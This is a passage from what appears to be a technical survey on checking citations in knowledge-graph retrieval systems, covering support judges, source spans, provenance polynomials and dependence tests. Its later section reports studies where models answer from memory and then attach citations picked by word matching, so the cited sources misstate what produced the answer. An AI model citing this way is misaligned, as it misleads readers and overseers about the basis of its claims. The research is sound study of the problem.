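*Beyond Questions* (2026), which measures what language models know, includes a judge prompt that suits the support check. The judge receives one triple to verify and a list of triples as evidence, then decides whether the list entails the triple, contradicts it or leaves it undetermined. If the evidence conflicts, the judge must choose "undetermined". A system that shows its evidence to readers should label conflicts separately, because the next step is to check the sources when evidence conflicts but to search again when it is missing.

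### How a judge can err

The automatic judge that needs the least compute measures how similar the claim is to the evidence, and it can be far too lenient. *SurveyGraph* (2026) reports such a test on 160 sentences with citations from machine-written academic surveys. All 160 counted as at least partly supported when compared only with the titles of the papers they cited. A harder test also compared each sentence with the title of a paper on the same topic that it did not cite. The cited title was the closer match for only 72 sentences (45%), so similarity was detecting little beyond the topic. T4 would probably score well on a similarity test, because it shares Gregory's name and "canonization status" with the question.

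A language model can follow the logic better, but it may fill a gap with facts from its training data. If that data included the fact that Husik was Gregory's grandson, a model acting as judge could accept T3 alone. Replacing the names with codes such as "person A" before judging should make this less likely.

A model can also mistake related facts for proof. Du and colleagues put part of PrimeKG, a public biomedical graph, in a model's prompt and asked whether pairs of entities were connected by a given kind of path. On two-hop questions, the model rejected only 8% of the unconnected pairs. For example, it agreed that the painkiller naproxen was connected to a blood cancer, although the evidence contained no such path. This experiment tested question answering, but a model judging citations also has to notice when a chain is incomplete.

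Summaries of a judge's verdicts can hide weak support. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), GPT-4.1 compared 200 medical claims with the research abstracts cited for them. It found that 53% of the abstracts entailed the claim, 1% contradicted it, and 46% were on the right topic but did not directly state it. The paper also reports a "non-contradiction rate" of 99%, which counts the 46% along with the 53%. Both contradictions turned out to be real errors, but that doesn't tell us how many of the 106 claims it judged to be entailed were also wrong.

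TripleCheck's automatic verdicts are also far from perfect, with an F1 of 0.70 on SciFact, a set of scientific claims labelled as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. González and colleagues list other systems that were also not trained on SciFact, and the best of these reached 0.79 on the same questions. Verdicts with this level of accuracy can suggest which claims a person should read first, but they can't replace the reading.

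Builders can test their own judge on GTSQA. Every required triple in its test set is necessary, so deleting any one should change the judge's verdict to "not established". With 1,622 questions and about three triples each, deleting one triple at a time gives nearly 5,000 broken citations, and reversing edges or swapping entities gives more. Builders can then count how many broken citations the judge passes and how many intact ones it rejects.

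The choice of test set matters because many labels are unreliable. Cattaneo and colleagues cite an estimate that only 30% to 60% of the questions in older sets such as WebQSP and CWQ are factually correct. An expert who reviewed some of TripleCheck's output found claims that SciFact labels as supported even though the abstracts don't support them.

### Why a missing edge doesn't make a claim false

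If T2 were missing from the graph, the claim that Husik is Gregory's grandson would fail the support check even though it is true. A false claim, such as "Gregory had only one child", can also be consistent with the example graph, because the graph has no edge for Aristaces, who by tradition was Gregory's second son.

A graph contradicts a claim only if it contains an edge that can't be true at the same time as the claim, such as a different date of birth for the same person. A second "child" edge isn't a contradiction, because people can have several children. TripleCheck flags a contradiction only when it finds an opposing statement in the graph or in a document. If it finds neither support nor opposition, it marks the claim as unsupported, which may just mean that the graph is incomplete.

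The text supplied to a model can have gaps too. SciFact labels the claim about vitamin B12 and homocysteine as unsupported by the abstract provided, but the claim is an established fact, and TripleCheck found evidence for it in its graph. About 10% of the claims that SciFact marks as unsupported or contradicted had support from the graph alone.

Models readily confuse "not found" with "false". In another test, Du and colleagues let a model search PrimeKG one step at a time. On two-hop questions it recognised only 34% of the real connections, often because it took a failed search as evidence that no relation existed. When a checker finds no edge between two nodes, it should therefore report only that, naming the nodes and the version of the graph it searched.

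A negative answer needs special care because no single edge can support it. When Du and colleagues asked whether a patient had a condition that ruled out a drug, they gave the model every condition for which PrimeKG lists that drug as contraindicated, and marked the list as complete. If none of the patient's conditions is on the list, the evidence supports the claim that PrimeKG lists no contraindication for this patient, but it doesn't show that the drug is safe.

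### What audits of citations have found

In their 2024 audit of G-Retriever, which used questions about SceneGraphs, He and colleagues also counted how many of each system's 100 responses cited only valid items. The baseline is the model that had only the graph vector:

| | Baseline | G-Retriever |
|---|---|---|
| Cited nodes that were in the graph | 31% | 77% |
| Cited edges that were in the graph | 12% | 76% |
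| Responses in which every cited item was valid | 8% | 62% |

He and colleagues describe this as a 54% reduction in hallucination, but 54 is the percentage-point difference between 8% and 62%. The share of responses with an invalid citation fell from 92% to 38%, a reduction of 59%. More than a third of G-Retriever's responses still cited a node or edge that didn't exist.

Without the graph's text, the baseline had no names to copy. He and colleagues say they left the text out because it consistently exceeds the input limits of language models. But the graphs in SceneGraphs average 1,396 tokens, which is over the 512 that G-Retriever allows for text but well under the 4,096 that Llama 2 can take. They could therefore have given the baseline the whole graph as text for many of these questions, which would have shown how much of the gain came from retrieval. The audit also doesn't compare G-Retriever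 with text-only retrieval, since neither system searched passages.

The audit also didn't test whether the cited nodes and edges support the answer. In the example about an elephant in the bushes, G-Retriever cited an edge that "connects" the two without giving its label. He et al. count this as an accurate reference, but an edge labelled "near" would not show that the elephant was in the bushes.

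Du and colleagues' newer audits check separately whether a cited edge exists and whether it supports the answer. One audit used 114 questions about whether a drug was contraindicated for a condition in someone's medical history. The model cited 85 edges, all of them in the evidence it had received, and 53 of these were the edge that decided the question. The remaining 38% is not a failure rate, because the right answer to half the questions was "no", and those questions had no deciding edge. On the 57 questions where the answer was "yes", the model cited an edge 55 times and chose the deciding edge 53 times.

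When Du and colleagues removed the deciding edge from those 57 questions, the model never cited it. It cited nothing in 9 cases and another supplied edge in 48. All 48 citations would pass an existence check, even though the edge that could justify a "yes" was gone.

Their other audit used a harder task, in which the model had to pick one of five drugs given to an intensive-care patient. Of the edges it cited, 79.5% existed in PrimeKG, and only 16.5% of its outputs gave the exact path to the answer. The audits differ in their questions, patients and prompts, so it is hard to say which difference matters most, but a good citation score on simple questions doesn't carry over to harder ones.

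### Readers who do the checking

In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) watched people check answers drawn from FoodAtlas, a graph extracted from more than 155,000 scientific papers. The graph links foods to the chemicals they contain and chemicals to diseases. In a preliminary study, five graduate students used a chat window next to two tables, one of matched entities and one of retrieved triples. The researchers planted errors, for instance by reversing positive and negative correlations in the prompts, and warned participants that the answers might be wrong.

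Participants still tended to read the answer first and then look for rows that agreed with it. One stopped after a couple of rows because the answer "looked right". Participants also mistook repeated names and row order for signs of importance, and had trouble piecing together a path from food to chemical to disease when its edges were in separate rows.

Lee and colleagues designed VArify, an interface for food scientists. It first shows a short summary of the retrieved evidence, and the user must tick a box to confirm they have reviewed it before the answer appears. The graph is laid out in three columns, with chemicals between diseases and foods, so a path runs across the screen. Names in the answer link to their nodes, and users can open the source sentence behind an edge. They can also see which node the system matched to each name, choose a different node and rerun the question.

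Six people with food-science experience tried VArify in sessions of about an hour. One of them wondered why a question about heart disease returned so little and found that the system had matched "heart disease" to "pulmonary heart disease", a narrower condition. Checking that the cited edges exist can't catch this kind of mistake, because the edges are real but belong to the wrong node. Another participant noticed that honey appeared in the answer but not in the graph. VArify lets a model answer some sub-questions without the graph, so its answers can contain claims with no edges to check.

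One participant found the delayed answer confusing, and two sometimes overlooked the box. A model also writes the evidence summary, so readers who rely on the summary may miss whatever it leaves out. If a fact is missing from the retrieved evidence and the reader doesn't already know it, nothing on the screen will show that it is missing.

Lee and colleagues didn't measure time or accuracy, or compare VArify with another interface, so we can't tell from their study whether people check better or faster with it. González and colleagues had one biomedical researcher review 30 claims with TripleCheck's evidence. The researcher found the breakdown into triples useful, but when only the graph supported a claim, tended to trust it and assume that the retrieval had missed the supporting text. That is risky when a program has extracted the graph. González and colleagues plan a larger study of accuracy,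 time and confidence.

They also cite a 2024 study in which Huang and colleagues tested a model that suggests new uses for existing drugs. Showing clinicians the multi-step paths behind its suggestions improved their accuracy, confidence and efficiency. This is encouraging, though checking a suggested drug differs from checking a written answer. In a test on finance questions, *Auditable by Construction* (2026) found that no set-up produced citations a reader could accept without inspection, but retrieval organised around an ontology, a formal scheme of the concepts in a field, reduced the checking needed.

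### What to show the reader

A display should present one claim at a time, with its edges in the order of the reasoning. For the Gregory question it could look like this:

```
Claim: Gregory the Illuminator's grandchild Husik is a saint.

  Gregory the Illuminator  -> child ->                Vrtanes   in graph
  Vrtanes                  -> child ->                Husik     in graph
  Husik                    -> canonization status ->  saint     in graph

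Support: established (judged by a model)
```

The reader can follow the family from one line to the next without searching a table. The result of the support check needs its own line, with a note of who or what made the judgment. Readers can otherwise mistake a row of "in graph" labels for proof. If the model had cited only T4, the display would show one valid edge with "not established" beneath it.

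Clicking a name should show a short description of its node and the other candidates the system considered, so that a reader can catch a wrong match. The display should visibly mark claims without edges. If a link is missing, it should name the link and list the searches that failed to find it. Readers should also be able to open the full retrieved subgraph with one click.

Letting the reader open each edge and read the sentence or record behind it is more useful than giving the whole answer a single confidence score. Such a score is hard to justify, and Lee and colleagues left it out because their system has no calibrated measure that covers claims, name matches, edges and sources together. For instance, "heart disease" and "pulmonary heart disease" are similar as text, but a high score for that match would have made the wrong node look reliable.

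## Tracing edges to their source documents

An "in graph" label shows only that an edge exists. If a program extracted the edge from text, the edge is a claim about what a passage means, and a reader must find the exact words to check it. This is easy only if the builder stored the location of those words when the program made the edge.

Estimates of how often extraction fails vary a lot. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) reports problems in only 2.4% of 6,014 triples that a model extracted during 100 research tasks. At that rate, if errors were independent, about 7% of answers that need a chain of three edges would rely on at least one bad edge.

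Bykampadi, Mokaria and colleagues (2026), in *From Extraction to Governed Memory*, found more errors. They used GPT-5 to build two graphs from the same 100 scientific texts. One graph kept nearly every extracted triple, and the other kept only triples that passed review by models. Human annotators judged a sample without knowing which graph each triple came from. Of 40 triples found only in the unreviewed graph, 15 had no support in the source, compared with 5 of 40 found only in the reviewed graph. The first figure probably overstates the error rate of the whole unreviewed graph, because it leaves out triples in both graphs.

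### What to store with each edge

Each edge needs an identifier, the source document, and the exact span of characters that supports it. For the nationality edge in the *Kafr Kasem* example, a record could look like this:

```
id:          id2
triple:      Borhane Alaouié | nationality | Lebanese
document:    article on Borhane Alaouié, saved copy, 1 March 2026
quotation:   Borhane Alaouié is a Lebanese film director
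span:        paragraph 1, characters 0 to 43
subject:     characters 0 to 15     Borhane Alaouié
relation:    characters 16 to 29    is a Lebanese
object:      characters 21 to 29    Lebanese
qualifiers:  none stated
extraction:  model and prompt version
review:      none yet
```

The saved copy is needed because later edits to the page can make the character positions wrong. Separate spans for the three parts of the triple let an interface highlight the word that supports each part, so the reader can see that "nationality" is an inference. *TRIAGE* (2026) also stores the section, the paragraph and sentence numbers, and the text of the sentence.

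Models are bad at counting characters, so the builder shouldn't ask the model for character positions directly. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) describes a more reliable method for summaries, which also works for triples. The model copies a quotation, and an ordinary program finds its position in the document. The program tries an exact match first, then a close one, and drops any claim whose quotation it can't find. This rules out invented quotations, but a real quotation may still not support the claim.

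If two articles both give Alaouié's nationality, the graph should hold two records with the same triple and different identifiers. A reader can then reject one article's sentence and keep the other's. A single merged edge marked "two sources" would not show which sentence came from which article. The two records may not be independent evidence, because one article may have copied the other. *Traceable Context-Enriched Knowledge Graph Generation with Induced Schemas* (2026) allows any number of records between the same two nodes, each with its own qualifiers, source and confidence score. It also stores each mention of a name, with its location, separately from the entity it refers to, so a wrong merge can be undone later.

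Bykampadi and colleagues also record the decision on whether to admit each triple, including whether a reviewer approved, revised or rejected it and why. Source spans make this checking possible, but their results suggest that spans alone do little to clean up a graph. Attaching spans and running a model-based check for support left the number of triples almost unchanged, at 2,912 compared with 2,881, and raised F1 against human labels only from 0.106 to 0.107. Full review cut the graph to 1,077 triples and raised F1 to 0.156, but used 2.7 times as many tokens per document as plain extraction.

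Some systems look for sources only after they have built the graph. Decostanzi, Corbane and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Disaster Storylines and Causal Knowledge Graphs*, extract causes and effects from model-written summaries of disasters, so the edges have no link to the original reports. Their system then turns each node or edge into a question, searches the reports, and writes a short explanation with citations. For a node labelled "infrastructure damage", the question might be what infrastructure was damaged, which assumes that some was. Even if the search finds good support, the passage may not be the one the edge came from, so it can't show how an error got into the graph.

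### How extraction goes wrong

Ma, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Worry About Quality*, compared the triples that different models extracted with the sentences needed to answer multi-hop questions. The models made the same kinds of mistake in different proportions. These examples are adapted from the paper:

| Error | What the source states | Extracted edge |
|---|---|---|
| Relation too vague | Jeremy Renner was nominated for the Best Actor award | (Jeremy Renner, associated with, Best Actor award) |
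| Relation not in the text | Karl Marx was born in Trier and studied in Bonn | (Trier, related to, Bonn) |
| Meaning reversed | A report does not link Drug A to a higher risk of stroke | (Drug A, associated with, higher risk of stroke) |
| Qualifier lost | Elon Musk founded SpaceX in 2002 | (Elon Musk, founded, SpaceX) |

All four edges would pass an existence check, and the one with the error about Drug A looks like an ordinary medical fact on its own. A reader can catch the error in seconds if the source sentence appears next to the edge.

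Tracing can't reveal an edge that the program failed to extract. In another of Ma and colleagues' examples, the graph records which chip powers the iPhone 13 and where Apple has its headquarters, but not that Apple designed the chip. The two recorded edges have good sources, but the edge that would connect them is missing.

Answer quality depends heavily on which model extracts the graph. Ma and colleagues ran LightRAG, a graph-based retrieval system, on graphs that different models had built from the same passages. On HotpotQA, another set of multi-hop questions, LightRAG's F1 was 4.8% with a graph built by the small model Qwen-3-1.7B and 28.2% with one built by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

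A true sentence can become dangerous advice if extraction drops a qualifier. *A2RAG* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that may make high-leverage trades in a region as long as daily volatility stays below 2%. An extraction program may keep only (Bank A, permitted in, Region X), so that the condition remains only in the source text. The answer "yes, Bank A may trade there" then passes both the existence check and the support check.

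Storing qualifiers with each edge helps when the program detects them. Liu and colleagues instead have their system follow edges to find relevant passages, and the model answers from those passages. They argue that an extracted graph often connects the right things even when it lacks the details. The drawback is that the reader has to go back to checking passages, because the edges show only how the system found them.

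The first of two opposite problems with names is that one entity can be stored as several nodes. In the financial records that Liu and colleagues describe, the same firm appears as "CFH", "CFH Clearing" and "[GUI] CFH". If the program doesn't recognise these as one firm, the graph splits the firm's facts among three nodes, and a search that starts at one node misses the facts attached to the others. *Less is More* (2025) gives a proof that if nobody merges names across passages, searching the graph amounts to picking separate triples, as ordinary retrieval would. The benefit of a graph therefore depends on merging names correctly.

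The opposite error, storing two people as one node, is harder to notice. Suppose the graph merges two men called Husik, one of them Gregory's grandson and the other a saint. The two edges now meet at the same identifier, so a program that compares identifiers finds nothing wrong, and both edges have accurate sources. A reader can discover the error only by opening both passages and seeing that the dates or places don't fit. An interface can help by showing the source passages for neighbouring edges side by side.

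### How GraphRAGProv computes an answer

In most of the systems covered so far, a language model writes the answer and lists the edges it used, and nothing guarantees that the list is accurate. GraphRAGProv, which El Amrani and Galárraga presented in October 2026, has a database compute the answer instead. It works in five steps:

1. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reads each paragraph and extracts triples. For each triple it also copies out quotations that support the subject, relation and object.
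2. A program finds the exact position of each quotation. If it can't, it asks the model for a correction, and it never accepts a quotation it can't locate as exact evidence.
3. The system stores every extraction as a separate record with its own identifier, even if another passage produced the same triple.
4. The model translates the question into SPARQL, a standard language for querying graphs made of triples.
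5. The database runs the query and returns the answer, along with a formula that lists the records behind it.

For the question about the director of *Kafr Kasem*, the query looks up the film's director and then that person's nationality. The database returns "Lebanese" and the formula $id_1 \cdot id_2$, where $id_1$ identifies the record for the director and $id_2$ identifies the record for his nationality. In the interface, clicking either identifier highlights the words its record came from. Users can also edit the query and see how the answer and its sources change.

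No model processes the answer after the query runs, so the model can't add a fact from memory at that stage. It could have added one earlier by extracting a triple that the passage doesn't support. If the query finds nothing, the system gives no answer because it has no text search or model to fall back on.

### Reading a provenance polynomial

Database researchers call the formula a provenance polynomial and have used the idea since 2007. Multiplication stands for records the query used together, and addition stands for alternative ways to reach the same answer (*A DBMS-independent approach for capturing provenance polynomials through query rewriting*, 2025). A program obtains the polynomial by rewriting the query to collect the identifiers of matching records as well as the answer.

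Suppose a third passage mentions that *Kafr Kasem* had a Lebanese director, without naming him, and the extraction program stores this as a direct edge from the film to "Lebanese". Call this record $id_3$. A query that accepts either route would return

$$P = id_1 \cdot id_2 + id_3$$

The answer follows from $id_1$ and $id_2$ together, or from $id_3$ alone. If a reader opens the source of $id_1$ and finds that it is about a different film, they can reject that record by setting it to zero:

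$$0 \cdot id_2 + id_3 = id_3$$

The graph still supports "Lebanese", but only through the third passage. The record $id_2$ may be accurate, but it no longer contributes, because Alaouié's nationality is relevant only if he directed the film. If the reader also rejects $id_3$, the polynomial is zero and the graph no longer supports the answer.

A program can do this arithmetic. *Data Flow Control* (2026) describes how to evaluate such polynomials with true and false instead of numbers, which shows whether an answer still exists. Setting every identifier to the number 1 gives $1 \cdot 1 + 1 = 2$, the number of derivations.

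The polynomial also shows why repeated extractions need separate records. Leave out $id_3$, and suppose that a second article gives Alaouié's nationality in a record called $id_4$. The polynomial is then

$$id_1 \cdot id_2 + id_1 \cdot id_4 = id_1 \cdot (id_2 + id_4)$$

The answer still holds if one of the two nationality records fails, but both derivations need $id_1$. A reader who has time to open only one source should therefore open $id_1$.

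Addition and multiplication can't express queries that depend on missing edges, such as which of a director's films won no award. *Semiring Provenance for Lightweight Description Logics* (2023) notes that SPARQL queries that subtract one set of results from another need a third operation. Even with that operation, there is no source passage to open for a missing edge.

### How many answers could be traced

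El Amrani and Galárraga tested GraphRAGProv on 200 questions from each of two multi-hop question sets, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA. They counted a trace as complete if every identifier in the polynomial led to a stored record with matching text.

| | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Query ran | 200 | 198 | 398 |
| Query returned an answer | 193 | 134 | 327 |
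| Complete trace to the text | 193 | 118 | 311 |

Of the 398 queries that ran, 71 returned nothing, and 64 of these were for MuSiQue questions. Another 16 MuSiQue queries returned an answer but no usable polynomial. Whenever the system produced a polynomial, all of its identifiers could be traced to the text.

These numbers don't measure how often the system answers correctly. They are also likely to be much higher than they would be in real use, because the models had the expected answer and the reasoning behind it while they built the graph and wrote the query. El Amrani and Galárraga also supplied the right passages, so the system didn't have to search for them. They describe the set-up as a way to examine traces and don't claim it would work as well on new questions.

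The four cases described in detail, three of which came up earlier, show what a trace can and can't reveal. For *Meesaya Murukku*, the trace leads to the word the model misread, "Indian", which describes the film, not its director. Every mechanical check passes, so only a person who reads the sentence can see the mistake. Access to the expected answer may have made this error more likely.

For the game *Labyrinth*, the extraction was correct, but the query that produced the right year left out the link between the game and its publisher. The polynomial accurately records a calculation that doesn't answer the question. The reader has to compare the query with the question to find this error, because it doesn't appear in the sources.

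Aldobrandino's father had two identifiers in the graph, and the question about his birth date returned nothing, so there was no polynomial to follow. El Amrani and Galárraga had to find the split by looking at the graph. Someone who saw only the empty result could easily conclude that the documents didn't give his birth date, when they did.

In the last case, the question asks for the source of the river that the Caledon flows into. The test set lists two passages as necessary, but GraphRAGProv answered correctly from one passage that contained both facts. A score based on retrieving the listed passages would penalise it and might count the case as a failure.

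These are selected examples, so we can't use them to estimate how many of the 311 complete traces contain a misreading like the one about *Meesaya Murukku*. That would require reading a random sample of the traces.

### Tracing answers in a commercial registry

Official records make tracing easier, but a graph built from them can still contain claims that a model extracted from text. In *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis*, Capozzi and Helbing (2026) built a graph from about seven million records in Switzerland's official gazette of company news. A company's registration number, address and capital come from structured fields in the record. Liquidators and creditors often appear only in the text of a notice, which may be in German, French or Italian, so GPT-4o mini extracts them.

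The graph marks entities from structured fields as "strong" and those the model extracted as "weak". About 11% of company nodes are weak, compared with 91% of person nodes. An answer about a company's address therefore usually comes from an official field, while an answer about who liquidated it probably comes from the model's extraction. An interface should show this difference next to each edge.

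Capozzi and Helbing also connect people to companies only through a node that holds the text of the notice, so the path from a person to a company passes through the source.

In a hand check of the extraction on 120 notices, nearly all the people the model named did appear in the notices. But about 30% of the roles it assigned to people and companies were wrong, and it missed about half of the actual roles. The model received only the first 2,000 characters of each notice, so it could not find anyone first mentioned after that point.

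The system groups nodes by name and ignores word order, so "Doe, John" and "John Doe" go in the same group. Official registration numbers allowed a test of this grouping for companies. About 14% of the numbers appeared in more than one name group, and 1.4% of the groups contained companies with different numbers. The gazette has no such number for people, so nobody can measure how often the system groups together different people who share a name. In one sample answer, the system warns that the records under a name may belong to different people.

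Capozzi and Helbing also checked the reference answers for 60 test questions against the original notices. The text of a notice directly supported only 14 of them. The other 46 needed several pieces of evidence, such as a notice combined with a structured field, another notice, or a link between two spellings of a name. To check answers like these, a reader needs to see every piece and how it fits in. All the pieces had a traceable source, but the questions came from the graph, so the audit doesn't show that the graph as a whole is accurate.

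The interface lets users open the database queries behind an answer and the records those queries returned. Capozzi and Helbing haven't yet tested whether this helps experts find errors.

### True edges that no passage supports

In *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified*, Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026) tested whether it is reasonable to treat an edge as false when no source for it can be found. They used questions from WebQSP and CWQ, and versions of the graph from which some of the triples needed to answer them had been randomly deleted. Two systems then tried to fill the gaps. Generate-on-Graph lets a language model supply missing edges from memory. Their own system, TGComplete, first looks for a passage and adds an edge only if the passage appears to support it.

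The researchers knew which triples were missing, so they could judge separately whether an edge was correct and whether it was verifiable. An edge is correct if it belongs to the complete graph, and verifiable if some passage in the collection establishes it. The collection held the full text of 6,040 Wikipedia articles. For each correct edge, they searched all the articles for any that mentioned both entities it connects, and a separate model judged whether the text supported the relation.

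Between 76% and 96% of the correct edges had no supporting passage, depending on the data set and the system. Many of the apparent matches were accidental. For example, the articles mention "English" and "Cyprus" together only because of James II of Cyprus, which doesn't show that people in Cyprus speak English.

A better search would probably narrow this gap. Kang and colleagues required one passage to support the whole edge, so they missed facts that a reader could piece together from two. They also left out tables, the summary boxes on Wikipedia pages, and the rest of the web. The edges came from Freebase, where many facts never had a source sentence. In a graph extracted from documents, every edge should have a passage that a reader can open, even if the extraction program misread it.

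A verifiable edge can still be false, because its source can be wrong. *Are Large Language Models Effective Knowledge Graph Constructors?* (2025) includes an answer that gave a value as 1.77, while another part of the source paper gave it as 1.78. Tracing the edge showed that the source paper was inconsistent.

Whether to keep a true edge without a source depends on what the graph is for. *Extracting ontology-compliant knowledge from scientific text describing irradiated materials* (2026) counts a triple as a hallucination if the text doesn't support it, even if the triple is correct. This rule makes sense for a graph meant to represent a set of documents, but it would remove many true facts from a general knowledge graph. An interface that keeps such edges should label them "no source found", never "false".

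In Kang and colleagues' experiment, requiring a source led TGComplete to reject some correct edges. With 40% deletion, between 24% and 50% of the edges it rejected were correct. Yet it answered about as many questions correctly as Generate-on-Graph. TGComplete scored 38.3% on CWQ and 68.3% on WebQSP, compared with 39.3% and 64.0% for Generate-on-Graph, and neither difference was statistically significant.

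The paper's explanation is that most of the added edges weren't needed. It uses the logs for questions each system answered correctly to check whether the answer depended on an added edge without textual support. In three of the four comparisons, 95–97% of correct answers did not depend on such an edge. The paper's summary gives only this range, but the fourth figure, for TGComplete on WebQSP, was 91.2%.

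This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because an answer counted as independent if the graph contained another route to it, even if the model hadn't taken it. Between 12% and 31% of the correct answers weren't reachable in the graph, so they presumably came from the model's memory, and these counted as independent too. The result shows that a builder can often leave out unsupported edges without losing correct answers, but not that the answers were easy to verify. When two annotators looked at 120 answers, they could verify only 5.0% of those from Generate-on-Graph and 6.7% of those from TGComplete.

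### Should a query or a model produce the answer?

The main advantage of a query is that its derivation is exact. The polynomial lists the records that determined the result, and rejecting a record has a predictable effect. The citations in a model-written answer are not guaranteed to list the sources that determined it, so rejecting a cited source may not have a predictable effect.

But one wrong relation name or one split node is enough to make a query return nothing, and almost a third of GraphRAGProv's MuSiQue queries came back empty even though the model had the expected answer. KAG, a 2025 system that also builds its graph from documents, works without the expected answer. According to El Amrani and Galárraga, it answered from retrieved subgraphs in 34% of cases on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 18% on MuSiQue, and it added text retrieval when the graph gave no result. The two systems work differently,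 so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a query-only system would leave many questions unanswered.

A model handles an untidy graph better. If two nodes had the name of Aldobrandino's father, it would probably treat them as the same man and give his birth date. That would be right here, but no edge supports it, and it would be wrong if the nodes were two men with the same name. A good prompt would have the model state this assumption so that the reader can check it.

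Queries are the better choice for counts and rankings. If the questions are predictable, developers can write and test the queries in advance, which would prevent mistakes like the one about *Labyrinth*. Capozzi and Helbing mostly do this. A model chooses a prepared query and fills in the names, the database returns the records, and the model writes the reply. The model can still make errors when writing the reply. In one conversation, it treated a company in liquidation as a separate firm connected to the original, and then overcounted the connected companies in its next reply.

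For open-ended questions, a system can run a query first and give the subgraph to a model only if the query returns nothing. It should tell the reader whether the query or the model produced the answer, because only the query's answer comes with an exact derivation. Builders should also log the empty results, since many will point to split nodes or missing edges they can repair.

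## Testing whether the answer depends on the cited evidence

If a model learned in training that Gregory the Illuminator's grandson was a saint, it can still cite T1, T2 and T3, and those citations will pass every check described so far.

Whether the system used the edges it cited matters when the graph changes. If a curator corrects Husik's status, a system that reads the edge will give the new answer, while one that answers from memory will keep giving the old one, perhaps citing the corrected edge. A dependence test makes such a change on purpose to see whether the answer changes too.

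### Citations added after the answer

Wallat and colleagues call this behaviour post-rationalization. Khan and Bhuyan asked a model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It named Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. They then copied four words of its answer to the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the article about Ledger was still in the prompt. It had apparently chosen its citation by matching words. In the Gregory example, a model could cite T4 for the same reason, because T4 contains both "canonization status" and "saint".

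Rewarding correct answers in training doesn't seem to help. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained this way from the same base model. Two followed the planted words about as often as the base model did, and the third followed them slightly more often.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often models answer from memory when it conflicts with the retrieved text. They replaced a date or number in the passages with a false one and asked the question again. Across six open models with up to 14 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could classify kept the original value, which was no longer in any passage. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of these claims had a citation, similar to the rate for claims that followed the passages.

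Abbas and colleagues also found that automatic support checks separated the two groups no better than chance. They attribute this to a model answering from memory and then picking a citation that agrees with its answer. That explanation holds in ordinary use, where the passage and the model's memory usually agree. In this experiment, however, the cited passages contradicted the answers from memory, so a good checker should have rejected those answers, and the four checkers they tried were evidently weak.

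### Five ways to change the evidence

Each test reruns the question with different evidence. In the table's example, the model answered "saint" and cited T1, T2 and T3, and the subgraph also contains T4 and some unrelated edges.

| Test | If the answer is still "saint" | If the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ask without any facts | The model can answer from memory or guess | It probably can't answer without help |
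| Remove the cited edges | Memory, a guess or other evidence was enough | The answer probably needed a cited edge |
| Remove as many random uncited edges | The answer is stable under small edits | The model may react to any edit |
| Keep only the cited edges | They are enough, perhaps with help from memory | Something uncited mattered |
| Change T3 to "blessed" | Memory or another edge outweighed T3 | If it becomes "blessed", the answer followed T3 |

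When testing the model without the facts, the builder has to drop the grounding instruction, or the model may decline to give an answer it could otherwise produce. A correct answer shows only that the model could have answered without the graph. One of Abbas and colleagues' models could produce the values in 220 of the tested claims without any passages, but when the passages gave a false value, it followed them in 191 of these cases. A wrong answer isn't conclusive either, because the model may be able to supply from memory that Husik was a saint and need the graph only for the fact that he was Gregory's grandson.

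Removing the cited edges can fail to reveal dependence when other edges support the same answer. If two edges from different articles both give Husik's status, deleting either one leaves the answer unchanged, even if the model relied on it. Kang and colleagues' experiment with added edges showed that other routes to an answer are common. If the builder has a formal query for the question, they can run it on the remaining edges. If the query still returns the answer, another route remains, and the builder should remove that too. T4 is harder to handle because it doesn't support the claim but still gives the model the word "saint" to guess from.

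Abbas and colleagues tested how well deletion identifies the claims that their changed-fact test had traced to memory. Removing one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Their explanation is that when evidence is redundant, the model can produce the same value from another passage or from memory.

The random removal shows how much the answer changes when the prompt loses facts that shouldn't matter. Rerunning the question with nothing changed is also useful. In one version of their test, Khan and Bhuyan planted words in passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The model cited those passages in 79% to 90% of the new answers, but the figure was 100% without the planted words, because they had selected passages that the model already cited. The 79% to 90% figure alone is therefore not strong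 evidence of post-rationalization.

A changed fact is usually the most informative test, because it predicts a specific new answer. It needs some care:

- The builder has to change every copy of the fact, including inverse edges, node descriptions and titles. Abbas and colleagues at first left titles alone, so a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could have 2029 in its text. Models that read the date in the title looked as if they were using memory, which roughly doubled the measured rates.
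- The value must not appear in the question, which the test leaves unchanged.
- The false value should be plausible. With Qwen2.5-7B, moving dates by 2 to 5 years gave a memory rate of 4.6%, but moving them by 120 to 200 years gave 16.3%.
- Some models notice the change. In about a quarter of its answers, Qwen2.5-14B gave the false value, stated the one it remembered and objected to the source. These answers need their own category, because the model clearly read the evidence but also knew the original value.

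For a question with several hops, the builder can also change a link in the middle. Suppose the builder edits T2 so that Vrtanes has a different child, and adds an edge that gives this child the status "blessed". A model that follows the chain should answer "blessed", while one that looks only for a familiar name with a canonization status will probably still answer "saint". Swapping in another question's whole subgraph, as Canedo did, is easier but can't show which edge the answer depended on.

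If the answer changes to match an altered fact in the graph, the test shows that the edge can determine the answer, which is what a reader needs to know if the graph may change. It doesn't prove that the original answer came from the graph, because the model's memory and the edge agreed in the original run, and either could have produced the answer.

Builders also have to decide whether to make the change in the prompt or in the graph. Editing the prompt tests only the model that writes the answer. Editing the graph and searching again tests the whole system, but the search may find a replacement for the missing edge.

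### An agent that visited twelve entities and cited two

Terrenzi and colleagues edited a graph they had built from 30 questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA and the paragraphs supplied with them, including irrelevant ones. The graph had 1,815 entities and 1,692 relationships. An agent using a Mistral model searched the graph, read text linked to its entities, and submitted an answer with citations. The model could answer five of the questions without the graph, so the researchers left those out of the removal tests. On the remaining 25, the agent visited about twelve entities per question and cited about two.

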